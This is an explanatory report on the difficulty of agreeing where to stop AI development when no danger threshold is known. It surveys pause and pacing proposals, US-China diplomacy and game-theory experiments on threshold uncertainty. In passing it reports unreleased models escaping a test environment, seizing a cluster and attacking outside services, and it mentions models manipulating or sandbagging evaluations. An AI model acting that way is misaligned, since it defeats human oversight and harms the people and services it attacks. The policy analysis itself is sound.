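# Agreeing where to stop AI development when no danger threshold is known

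## Background: proposals to stop or slow AI

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have called on governments to halt or slow AI development before the technology becomes catastrophically dangerous. They fear that people will use AI to make biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks, and that AI systems will escape human control. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

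An agreement to stop AI development needs a stopping point, a level that the parties promise not to pass. Ideally it would be somewhat short of the danger point, the level at which AI development would become catastrophic. But nobody knows where the danger point is, or even whether there is a single one. Mistrust and cheating also make agreement harder, but even two governments that wanted to stop and fully trusted each other would have to decide where to stop.

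### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all build them. Each model is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

Developers adjust those numbers in two stages. In pre-training, they run the network through trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network predicts each next token, and an automatic procedure shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it only continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers make the model useful by giving it examples of good answers. They then set it tasks, many of them with answers a computer can check, and reinforce whatever it did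 in the successful attempts. The company then runs the finished model for customers or its own staff, which engineers call inference.

Any limit on AI development needs to consider how models are used as well as how they are trained. A model often answers a question better when it uses more computation, so capability can rise without a new training run. Companies also use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Taken far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

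Training compute is the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. For pre-training there is a serviceable rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. (If a network uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.) Training a network with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). One chip sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 1,900 years to do this, but twenty thousand such chips would need about five weeks. Assembling that many chips takes deliberate effort, which is a large part of why people who want to set limits focus on compute.

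More compute raises capability because it allows a larger network, more data or more practice in post-training. A network's errors in predicting text fall at a fairly regular rate as compute grows, but its practical abilities improve much less regularly. A developer who can forecast the next model's error rate may therefore still not know what that model will be able to do. Better algorithms also raise capability. With a training method that is twice as efficient, a developer can match last year's model using half the compute, or use the same compute to get a model that would once have needed twice as much. A cap on compute alone therefore slows the growth of capability but does not stop it.

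### Halting, pacing and stopping on a condition

A halt stops the advance of frontier capabilities, temporarily or indefinitely, but need not affect models already in use. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in summer 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes one simple way to impose a halt, which is to order companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. The group concedes that this would not stop all progress, because companies could stockpile training data for later and their staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

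Pacing slows the advance of AI without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, says pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He is explicit that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, calls the term vague, and under its own version AI might still improve much faster than it does today. AI Futures Project defines pacing the frontier more exactly, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level come into being within a given jurisdiction. Somebody still has to specify that level, which pacing had seemed to make unnecessary.

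A conditional stop has the form "if the model can do X, then stop". *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues for this form over a negotiated limit on the speed of development. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants Washington and Beijing to agree on warning signs that would trigger a stop. Examples are a rapidly growing share of AI research that AI performs on its own, and increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations. Waiting until a model can already replicate itself or evade control might leave no time to intervene.

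IFP also favours an "if-then" rule. If some kind of automated AI research crosses a threshold, companies would have incentives to move staff and computing power out of it and into safety work or spreading existing AI. People disagree about slowing down partly because they disagree about how far automation can go, and IFP thinks a concrete threshold might let them compromise without settling that question. A sceptic who expects no model to reach the threshold would give up little by signing.

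### What any agreement has to settle

Whichever form the parties choose, they have to decide what quantity to limit, where to set the limit, who will measure the quantity, and when the limit will end.

Proposals to stop or slow AI aim to limit danger, but danger can't be measured directly. They therefore use measurable proxies, such as training compute, scores on capability tests, or the age of the models a company may use in its own research. AI Futures Project likes these proxies because auditors can verify them, but considers them all imperfect. A direct estimate of risk would be closer to the goal, but it would depend on the judgement of assessors, whom companies would have an incentive to pressure.

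Not knowing where the danger point lies makes it hard to agree on the level at which to stop AI development. This is called threshold uncertainty, and it is different from uncertainty about how bad it would be to pass that point. Parties can be quite sure that a catastrophe would be unbearable and still have no idea whether it is one model generation away or ten.

The company that builds a model knows the most about it and gains the most from flattering measurements. AI Futures Project raises the possibility that developers would train models to underperform when auditors test them, though it thinks auditors could probably catch this. Amodei would place outside evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. This helps within one country, but Wagman points out that the US government would still have to find out whether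 China is complying, and the Chinese government whether an American laboratory is continuing in secret.

A limit on AI development can end on a set date, when a condition is met, or by a later decision. A date is clear, but the world may be no safer when it arrives. A condition such as "once it is safe" ties the limit to its purpose but leaves open who decides what is safe.

### The calls since 2023

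The first call to draw wide attention was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They did not say how to measure a system's power. No leading company paused. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could have used the extra months well. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

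In September 2025 a group that included Nobel laureates and AI developers called for an international agreement on red lines, meaning capabilities, behaviours or uses that states would prohibit. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the group wanted the lines in force, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, but did not say what the lines should be. As of December 2026, no such agreement exists.

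In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, offered a far more detailed proposal. They drafted an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, centred on limits on training compute. In the July 2026 version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) judge that the scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will is missing.

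In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They wanted the means to slow down, but left open whether and when to use them. According to the think tank IFP, the request rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. The letter contains no specific justification for any of these claims, so IFP looked for evidence.

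IFP found the most evidence for the claim about automation. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human would need, has been doubling roughly every seven months. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation in 2028. It is less clear whether partial automation has already sped up AI progress. Anthropic's own tests put its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend line, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP concludes that the risks are hard to evaluate on this evidence, but serious enough to justify preparing now.

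Also in July, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the incident changed the tone of the debate. In a September essay, Amodei called for pacing, citing the incident and AI's growing role in building AI. The essay proposes independent evaluators inside companies, then coordinated limits among companies in democracies, then coordination with China. Wagman grants that it is reasonable to wonder about commercial motives when the leaders of a race ask for it to slow, but finds the suspicion much harder to sustain after that summer.

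The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that includes speed limits on self-improving AI. It also rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because Amodei believes that the benefits of AI are too great, that authoritarian states must not develop it first, and that careful developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This is the loosest form of conditional stop, because the promise doesn't specify what evidence would change the company's mind.

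### Where governments stand in December 2026

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a stopping point. The US government has objected on principle to international limits. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi early in 2026, according to the American news site Common Dreams. At home the administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary framework for assessing what frontier models can do in cyberattacks. Three days later President Donald Trump told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

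The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed at the end of September, follows the same pattern. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not just AI far beyond human ability. Six AI companies signed the Accord and promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). These commitments cover how companies supervise their work, but don't limit how capable a model may be or how quickly the next one may follow. The Accord has no legal force, although the administration was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

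The United States has agreed to talk with China about AI. Before the negotiations began, one analyst expected the two sides to start with basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington for three days in late September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council confirmed both in nearly identical words, but used "AI" where the White House used "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

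The dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents. It includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), which reports on a speech by Bessent, who presented the plan in November. When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

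The incident channel, often called a hotline, is the most concrete measure the two governments have agreed on, but its terms are still vague. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents the parties must report, or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria for which incidents to report, one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

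## The argument that no stopping point can be agreed

Suppose the American and Chinese governments went beyond a hotline and tried to choose a stopping point together. According to one argument, they would fail even if both sincerely wanted to succeed:

1. The parties want to avoid a catastrophe caused by AI.
2. To avoid it, they must stop before AI development reaches the danger point.
3. Nobody can tell where the danger point is before AI reaches it.
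4. No proposed stopping point is therefore better founded than one slightly further on.
5. Every party gains something by going slightly further, so whatever line one party proposes, another can press for a later one.

The parties therefore never settle on a line, although all of them want one.

### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

Von Wendt (2022) raised this difficulty before the current debate, in *Where are the red lines for AI?* Von Wendt thought it likely that within twenty years people would be able to build an AI that threatened humanity's existence before they knew how to control it. The only way out would be for everyone to refrain from building "dangerous" AI, and von Wendt asked what exactly "dangerous" means.

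Some people doubt that a halt can work because no danger threshold is known. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and judges that conditions for cooperation are worse for AI on most counts. One reason is that people may not be able to say which capabilities are dangerous until developers have built them. Another is that testing for a dangerous capability requires building the system that an agreement would restrict. But Dasdan also points to secret training runs and the lack of a world authority, so this pessimism doesn't rest on the missing threshold alone. Amodei, who calls a halt infeasible, gives entirely different reasons.

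Others agree that the danger threshold is unknown and conclude that AI development must stop early. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft of the MIRI treaty, Scher (2025) said, "We also don't know where the line is." Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, and argued for stopping now or pretty soon. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, goes further, concluding that preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely" because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are.

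In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) also wants a pause now. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision. The figure reflects basic disputes about AI safety that Irving expects to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course.

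People who want to stop early only need to claim that earlier stopping points are safer, so they can accept that no stopping point is better justified than the next. For example, a government might think the danger point is equally likely to fall at any of the next ten model generations. Stopping after two generations would then carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and stopping after three would carry a 30% risk. No generation stands out, but the government can still rank every possible stopping point by risk. To choose one, it has to decide how much risk another generation's benefits are worth.

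That decision also depends on how much harm an early stop would do. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little, and sees little risk that a society that stopped AI would fail to restart it. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, disagrees, arguing that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment and that a pause would probably scare investors off for a long time. wolajacy would consider a permanent pause worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

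A third response is to prepare to stop without yet choosing where. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to judge how risky the next step is from the ability to hold back. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants society to develop the means to hold back so that it can use them if stronger evidence of danger appears. This works only if the evidence arrives in time, and Irving doubts that it will.

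### Four meanings of "no threshold"

People who say that nobody can define a threshold may mean any of four things, each of which calls for a different remedy.

Danger may rise gradually, with no onset, as seems to be the case with hacking. According to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks two years before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. In controlled tests, Mythos Preview carried out attacks that would take human professionals days. Each model in between was somewhat better than the last, and none marks the moment when hacking by AI became dangerous. If danger rises this way, researchers have no onset to find, and the parties would have to choose a line themselves.

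Alternatively, the danger may begin at a definite point that nobody knows. Recursive self-improvement is the usual example, because it might suddenly carry progress beyond human control. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating research tasks will cause any such jump, because people will still have to do the work between the tasks. But he makes an exception for a fully closed loop, which would have no people left in it to oversee the work. If the danger does begin at an unknown point, the parties need a safety margin, and research can help by narrowing down where that point might be.

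The danger point may also be easy to describe but impossible to measure in time. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Nobody can run the full test, because a swarm that passed it would have caused the catastrophe. Evaluators have to use simulated networks instead, and they can't begin until the model exists. In such cases the parties need a proxy they can measure earlier, such as training compute or success at a smaller version of the task.

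Finally, the parties may agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk to accept. Two governments could both estimate that the next generation of models has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. One might think the cures and economic growth are worth that risk, and the other might not. Better measurement would not settle this, so the governments would have to bargain, and one might accept a stricter limit than it wanted in return for something else.

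The argument conflates these meanings. If danger rises gradually, there is no danger point to stop before, so the parties have to decide how much danger to allow. If they disagree about acceptable risk, they would still disagree even if they knew exactly where the danger point was.

Amodei argues that the danger also depends on how companies build AI. Whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends partly on how carefully its developers trained it. On this view, an ability that is tolerable in a well-guarded model could be catastrophic in a careless company's model, so a single limit for everyone is harder to justify. But the parties could raise the level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous by improving their safeguards.

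### How far ahead developers can see

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues against pacing by comparing AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had earlier likened Amodei's proposal to slowing down to about 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after reading the details in Amodei's second essay. In either case, Häggström thinks the driver should stop. But slowing down does help if the driver can see far enough ahead to brake, so it matters how well developers can predict what their next model will do.

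Mythos Preview's hacking ability worried Anthropic so much that the company launched a programme of more than $100 million to secure critical software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill into one index. Most of these tests measured how well a model can exploit a software flaw rather than find one. Scores had risen in roughly a straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

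The evidence was less clear on finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but part of the rise may reflect more searching, because Anthropic was offering up to $100 million worth of free use. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models had already been very good at finding flaws. Even with the finished model in use, outsiders could not tell how much better it was at this task.

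Testing during training might not have given enough warning. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but the version that Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. An evaluator who tested only the early version would have missed most of the improvement. Several older tests could not measure the improvement because the best models already scored near the maximum.

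This is one model in one field, and Epoch AI compared it with a public trend, not with whatever Anthropic had privately predicted. The result still gives a rough idea of how uncertain such forecasts are. A government that relied on the trend to stop short of this level of hacking would have been about seven months too late. A margin of thirteen months would have covered even the top of the estimated range. Stopping that early would be a large sacrifice in a fast-moving industry, but a forecast with this much error is still far better than none.

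Broad measures of capability, such as the length of the tasks that models can complete, have risen more steadily. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, describes a dispute over whether Mythos Preview broke the overall trend. The writer Ramez Naam calculated that it was a leap only compared with Anthropic's earlier models, which had trailed OpenAI's. By his calculation, it was narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models, and the field as a whole had not accelerated. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the calculation meant much. Amodei, who sees more of Anthropic's unreleased work than Naam or Greenblatt, says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026.

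The average can rise steadily even when particular skills jump suddenly, because other skills lag. Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a straight line on a graph can also conceal a huge jump in practical impact. For example, if an attack requires twenty steps in a row, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete the attack about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). If its success rate per step rises to 95%, it will complete the attack about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

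Steady trends can therefore help the parties predict when AI will reach a given score, but they don't reveal which score is dangerous.

### Lines that people draw for themselves

People may be able to agree where to stop AI development even if nobody can locate the point where it becomes dangerous. The ancient Greek paradox of the heap shows what is wrong with the argument that they can't. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that no pile of sand is a heap, however large. That is false, but philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning fails. Some, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that one particular grain makes the difference and nobody can know which. Others hold that a growing pile becomes a heap by degrees. People disagree in a similar way about whether the danger from AI begins at a hidden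 point or rises gradually. But both groups of philosophers accept that heaps exist, and a builder can order sand by the tonne without resolving the paradox.

Legislators face the same problem and solve it with bright lines, which are precise limits that remove the need to judge each case. A car travelling at 51 km/h carries only 4% more energy than one at 50, yet 50 km/h is a common speed limit in towns. Most countries treat people as adults from the age of 18, although people mature gradually. Britain, France and West Germany all used 21 until the 1970s, so the exact number is partly a convention. Evidence rules out extremes such as a speed limit of 5 km/h or an age of majority of 40, and within the remaining range a clear number is usually better than none.

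Legislators can study thousands of crashes and change a speed limit, but an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. Dasdan notes that governments agreed on treaties for chemical and nuclear weapons only after armies had used the weapons. This is a good reason to worry that the parties will put the line in the wrong place, but it doesn't show that they can't agree on one.

That conclusion also requires the premise that the parties would either refuse any partly arbitrary line or accept one and then fail to keep to it.

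Each party can press for a later line, but that doesn't mean it will refuse an earlier one. The seller of a house can always ask for a little more, and there is no natural price at which to stop, but people sell houses every day because both sides prefer a deal to no deal. Showing that an AI agreement would fail requires showing that some party prefers no agreement to any line the others would accept. There may well be such parties. Carlsmith observes that a government that doesn't believe in the risk would not want everyone to slow down in the first place. But such a government does not want to avoid an AI catastrophe in the sense the argument assumes, and it would refuse even if the danger point were known.

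Unlike house buyers, negotiators over AI face the problem that development continues while they talk, so a party that delays gets some of what it wants without any agreement. That party may also have a respectable reason to ask for a later stopping point. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the view that safety work is most useful just before AI becomes dangerous, so the best plan might be to get as close as possible and then stop. That plan requires a good idea of where the danger begins, so anyone who accepts the argument's third premise can't consistently rely on the plan.

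The doubt about whether parties would keep to an agreed line is harder to dismiss. Drivers obey speed limits partly because police enforce them, and Carlsmith notes that no body sets and enforces rules between states as a national government does within its borders. Informal lines also have a discouraging record. Researchers keep spelling out which AI behaviours should count as red lines, and, in David Manheim's words, "then they happen." But those lines were mostly warnings, and no developer had promised a rival to stop at them.

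Carlsmith argues that a real promise might do better. In an illustrative example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence while its rival holds back, and 10% if neither rushes. A country facing those odds would have good reason to keep its promise as long as its rival did. Dasdan also accepts that mutual restraint could be stable if no party gains by breaking it alone.

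But Carlsmith's example compares restraint with rushing ahead, and a government tempted to cheat might be considering a model only slightly larger than the agreement allows. That model would add little danger and still give the government a real advantage, and the same would be true of the next small step. Many drivers go a little over the speed limit because they know the police tolerate it. An agreement on AI could erode in the same way unless its members respond to small breaches as well as large ones.

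## How cooperation fares when the danger point is unknown

Whether an agreement can withstand small breaches depends on how much each breach harms the party that commits it. Economists study the temptation to breach with two simple games. In both, two governments choose whether to hold back or go further with AI, and each cares only about its own result. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one government, with higher numbers being better.

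| Game | Both hold back | It alone goes further | Its rival alone goes further | Both go further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination game | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by going further whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. Both governments therefore go further and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3 each. Promises don't help, because each side gains by breaking its own.

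The only change in the coordination game is that going further alone brings 2 instead of 4, perhaps because it risks a catastrophe that would also hurt the government that caused it. A government that trusts its rival to hold back therefore does best by holding back too. Both holding back is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither government can gain by changing only its own choice. Both going further is also a Nash equilibrium, because a government that holds back alone gets nothing. The governments therefore need to reassure each other that they will hold back, but after that neither has a reason to cheat.

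### How a known threshold enforces an agreement

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) showed that a dangerous threshold can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and that uncertainty about where the threshold lies can turn it back. In the paper's model, each country can cut its emissions, and all countries suffer a catastrophe unless the cuts add up to a certain total. For AI, the equivalent of an emissions cut is a unit of restraint, such as a model generation that a country could have built but didn't.

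Countries can make some cuts cheaply, but avoiding the catastrophe also takes expensive ones. Whether a country makes these depends on three quantities:

- X is the country's own loss if the catastrophe happens.
- cB is what the country pays for one more unit of expensive restraint.
- b is the benefit it gets from that unit even when no catastrophe is at stake, such as slightly less gradual warming. Every other country gets the same benefit.

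Since cB is larger than b, no country would make an expensive cut for b alone. But suppose everyone knows the threshold exactly, and all the other countries are doing their share. If the last country does one unit less than its share, it saves cB − b but brings on the catastrophe and loses X. It will do its share as long as X exceeds everything it could save by shirking. The threat of catastrophe therefore enforces the agreement without a court or police force. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because no country can reach the threshold alone, so the countries have to talk first.

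Now suppose the countries know only that the threshold lies somewhere between a minimum, Qmin, and a maximum, Qmax, with every point in between equally likely. To be safe, they have to reach Qmax together. If one country then does a unit less, catastrophe is no longer certain. Its probability rises from zero to 1/(Qmax − Qmin), so the country's expected loss is X/(Qmax − Qmin). It still saves cB − b. It will keep to the agreement only if

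X/(Qmax − Qmin) ≥ cB − b

which is the same as

Qmax − Qmin ≤ X/(cB − b).

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, call the right-hand side the dividing line. If the range of possible thresholds is narrower than this, full restraint is an equilibrium. If the range is wider, each country keeps gaining by doing a little less, until none of the expensive restraint is left.

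The countries would still be better off as a group if they all did their share. When one of ten countries withholds a unit, all ten face a higher risk, but that country counts only its own part of the loss. If the threshold is known, that part is enough to deter it from withholding. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, each unit accounts for so little of the expected loss that no single unit seems worth contributing.

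### What happened when people played the game

For the 2012 paper, Barrett and Dannenberg had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play the game for money in groups of ten. They did not mention climate change to the students. Buying poker chips represented restraint. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged how many chips they would buy themselves, but neither was binding.

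Half of the groups knew that they needed 150 chips. The others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel determined it after they had contributed. In each condition, half of the groups faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20.

When the players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. The other two failed because one player in each bought far fewer chips than promised. When the players did not know the threshold, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the remaining four, and it occurred in all four when the wheel was spun. Not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference.

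Players who didn't know the threshold agreed less on a target and were less willing to meet it. Among players who knew the threshold, 83% to 94% proposed exactly 150 chips. Among those who didn't, only about a third proposed 200, the one total that would have guaranteed safety. Their average proposal, about 166 chips, was still higher than in the groups that knew the threshold, but they then bought fewer than 80. Many said in a questionnaire that they had meant their proposals to encourage others. So these groups failed mainly because members did not do what they had said, and only partly because they wanted different targets.

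The 2014 paper tests the dividing line. In the poker-chip game, X is €15, cB is €1 and b is €0.05, so the line falls at 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Cooperation should be possible if the range of possible thresholds is 10 chips wide and should fail if it is 20. Barrett and Dannenberg compared five conditions with 100 students in each. In every condition, the average threshold was 150 and a player saved €0.95 by withholding an expensive chip.

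| Chips needed | Expected loss from withholding one chip | Result in ten groups | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | Nine had no chance, and one had a 7% chance | 18% |

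Success collapsed between the second row and the third, as the formula predicts. Honesty declined more gradually. The results for 150 and for 100–200 are identical to those of the 2012 experiment, so Barrett and Dannenberg apparently reused those groups, and only the three middle rows are new evidence. That leaves ten groups on each side of the predicted collapse, but the difference between them is still too large to be due to chance.

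The theory's one error was predicting that players beyond the dividing line would buy no chips. Most bought some, especially the cheap ones, but not enough to prevent catastrophe.

### Unknown odds, repeated play and early warnings

Players in these games knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but nobody has comparable odds for AI. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) examined what happens when people don't know the odds either. They gave 180 students €40 each and put them in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left.

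Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it could be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240, all equally likely. In the third condition, the experimenters sent one student to another room to distribute 52 balls among the thirteen possible values however the student liked, without telling the student why. Nobody else, including the experimenters, knew the odds until the game was over.

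The groups that knew the threshold paid €121.2 on average, and all of them succeeded. Groups that knew only the odds paid €101.4, and groups that knew neither paid €83.0. With only ten groups in each condition, the effect of knowing the odds is less certain than the effect of knowing the threshold. Unknown odds also made group totals vary more, from €26 to €118.

A group's first-round payments predicted its later payments well under both kinds of uncertainty. When the odds were unknown, the players' initial proposals predicted almost nothing. In that condition, 40% of players said they had paid less than they planned because others had paid little. A first payment costs something, so it is better evidence of good faith than a proposal. If governments behave similarly, an early, visible sacrifice, such as delaying a model, would help an agreement more than a declaration about where to stop.

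Uncertainty did less harm in this game than in the poker-chip game. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) found the same with a similar ten-round game in Australia, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. When the threshold could lie anywhere from $0 to $240, their groups had a 42% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the comparable figure in the one-shot game was close to zero. Players may have done better because they could see each other's payments after every round and respond to them. But the two games also differ in group size and payoffs, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

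Hurlstone and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an early warning can help a group that starts out uncertain about the threshold. Halfway through the game, some groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Groups given the wider range had a 38% chance of success, no better than the 42% for groups given no warning. The narrower range clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, and the chance of success was 61%, compared with 90% when players knew the threshold from the start. With ten groups per condition, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance.

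Even after the narrow warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe. That total required $22 from each player, compared with $20 to reach the middle of the range. Most groups paid an amount near the middle, which gave them roughly even odds of being safe. Negotiators who agreed to stop midway between high and low estimates of the danger point would make the same mistake.

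A warning may also reveal that the threshold is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 people in groups of five. Each group had 200 tokens, 40 per player. Some groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They contributed much more after the warning, but only 28% and 36% of them, respectively, reached 150 tokens, hardly better than the 28% of groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the beginning.

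In the same experiment, every group succeeded when it knew it needed 100 tokens, but only 64% did when they knew they needed 150. So groups can fail even when they know the threshold, if staying on the safe side of it means giving up a lot. An AI agreement would face the same problem if scientists found that the danger point was close and companies had already spent heavily on developing AI beyond it.

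Someone also has to pay for the research that narrows the range. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026), which counts the spread of AI among these dilemmas, models players who can pay to learn the threshold before deciding whether to contribute. This knowledge is never worth more to a single player than the cost of contributing, because its only use is to show when contributing would be worthwhile and when it would be wasted. Players therefore buy it only if it is much cheaper than contributing, and expensive information lowers the group's chance of success.

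In the model, sharing the information lets cooperation take hold at lower levels of risk. Once the risk is high enough for this, players who pay for information still earn more than those who rely on others to buy it. Deliberately false information does serious damage, particularly when it comes from well-connected players, but honest errors do not. These are mathematical results, not observations of people, but they support the idea that governments should jointly fund research into dangerous capabilities rather than depend on companies with a reason to mislead them.

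### What carries over to AI

No governments played these games, which were not about AI, so whether the results apply to AI is debatable. The percentages depend on the stakes the experimenters chose. The formula is a better guide because it shows what happens when the stakes change.

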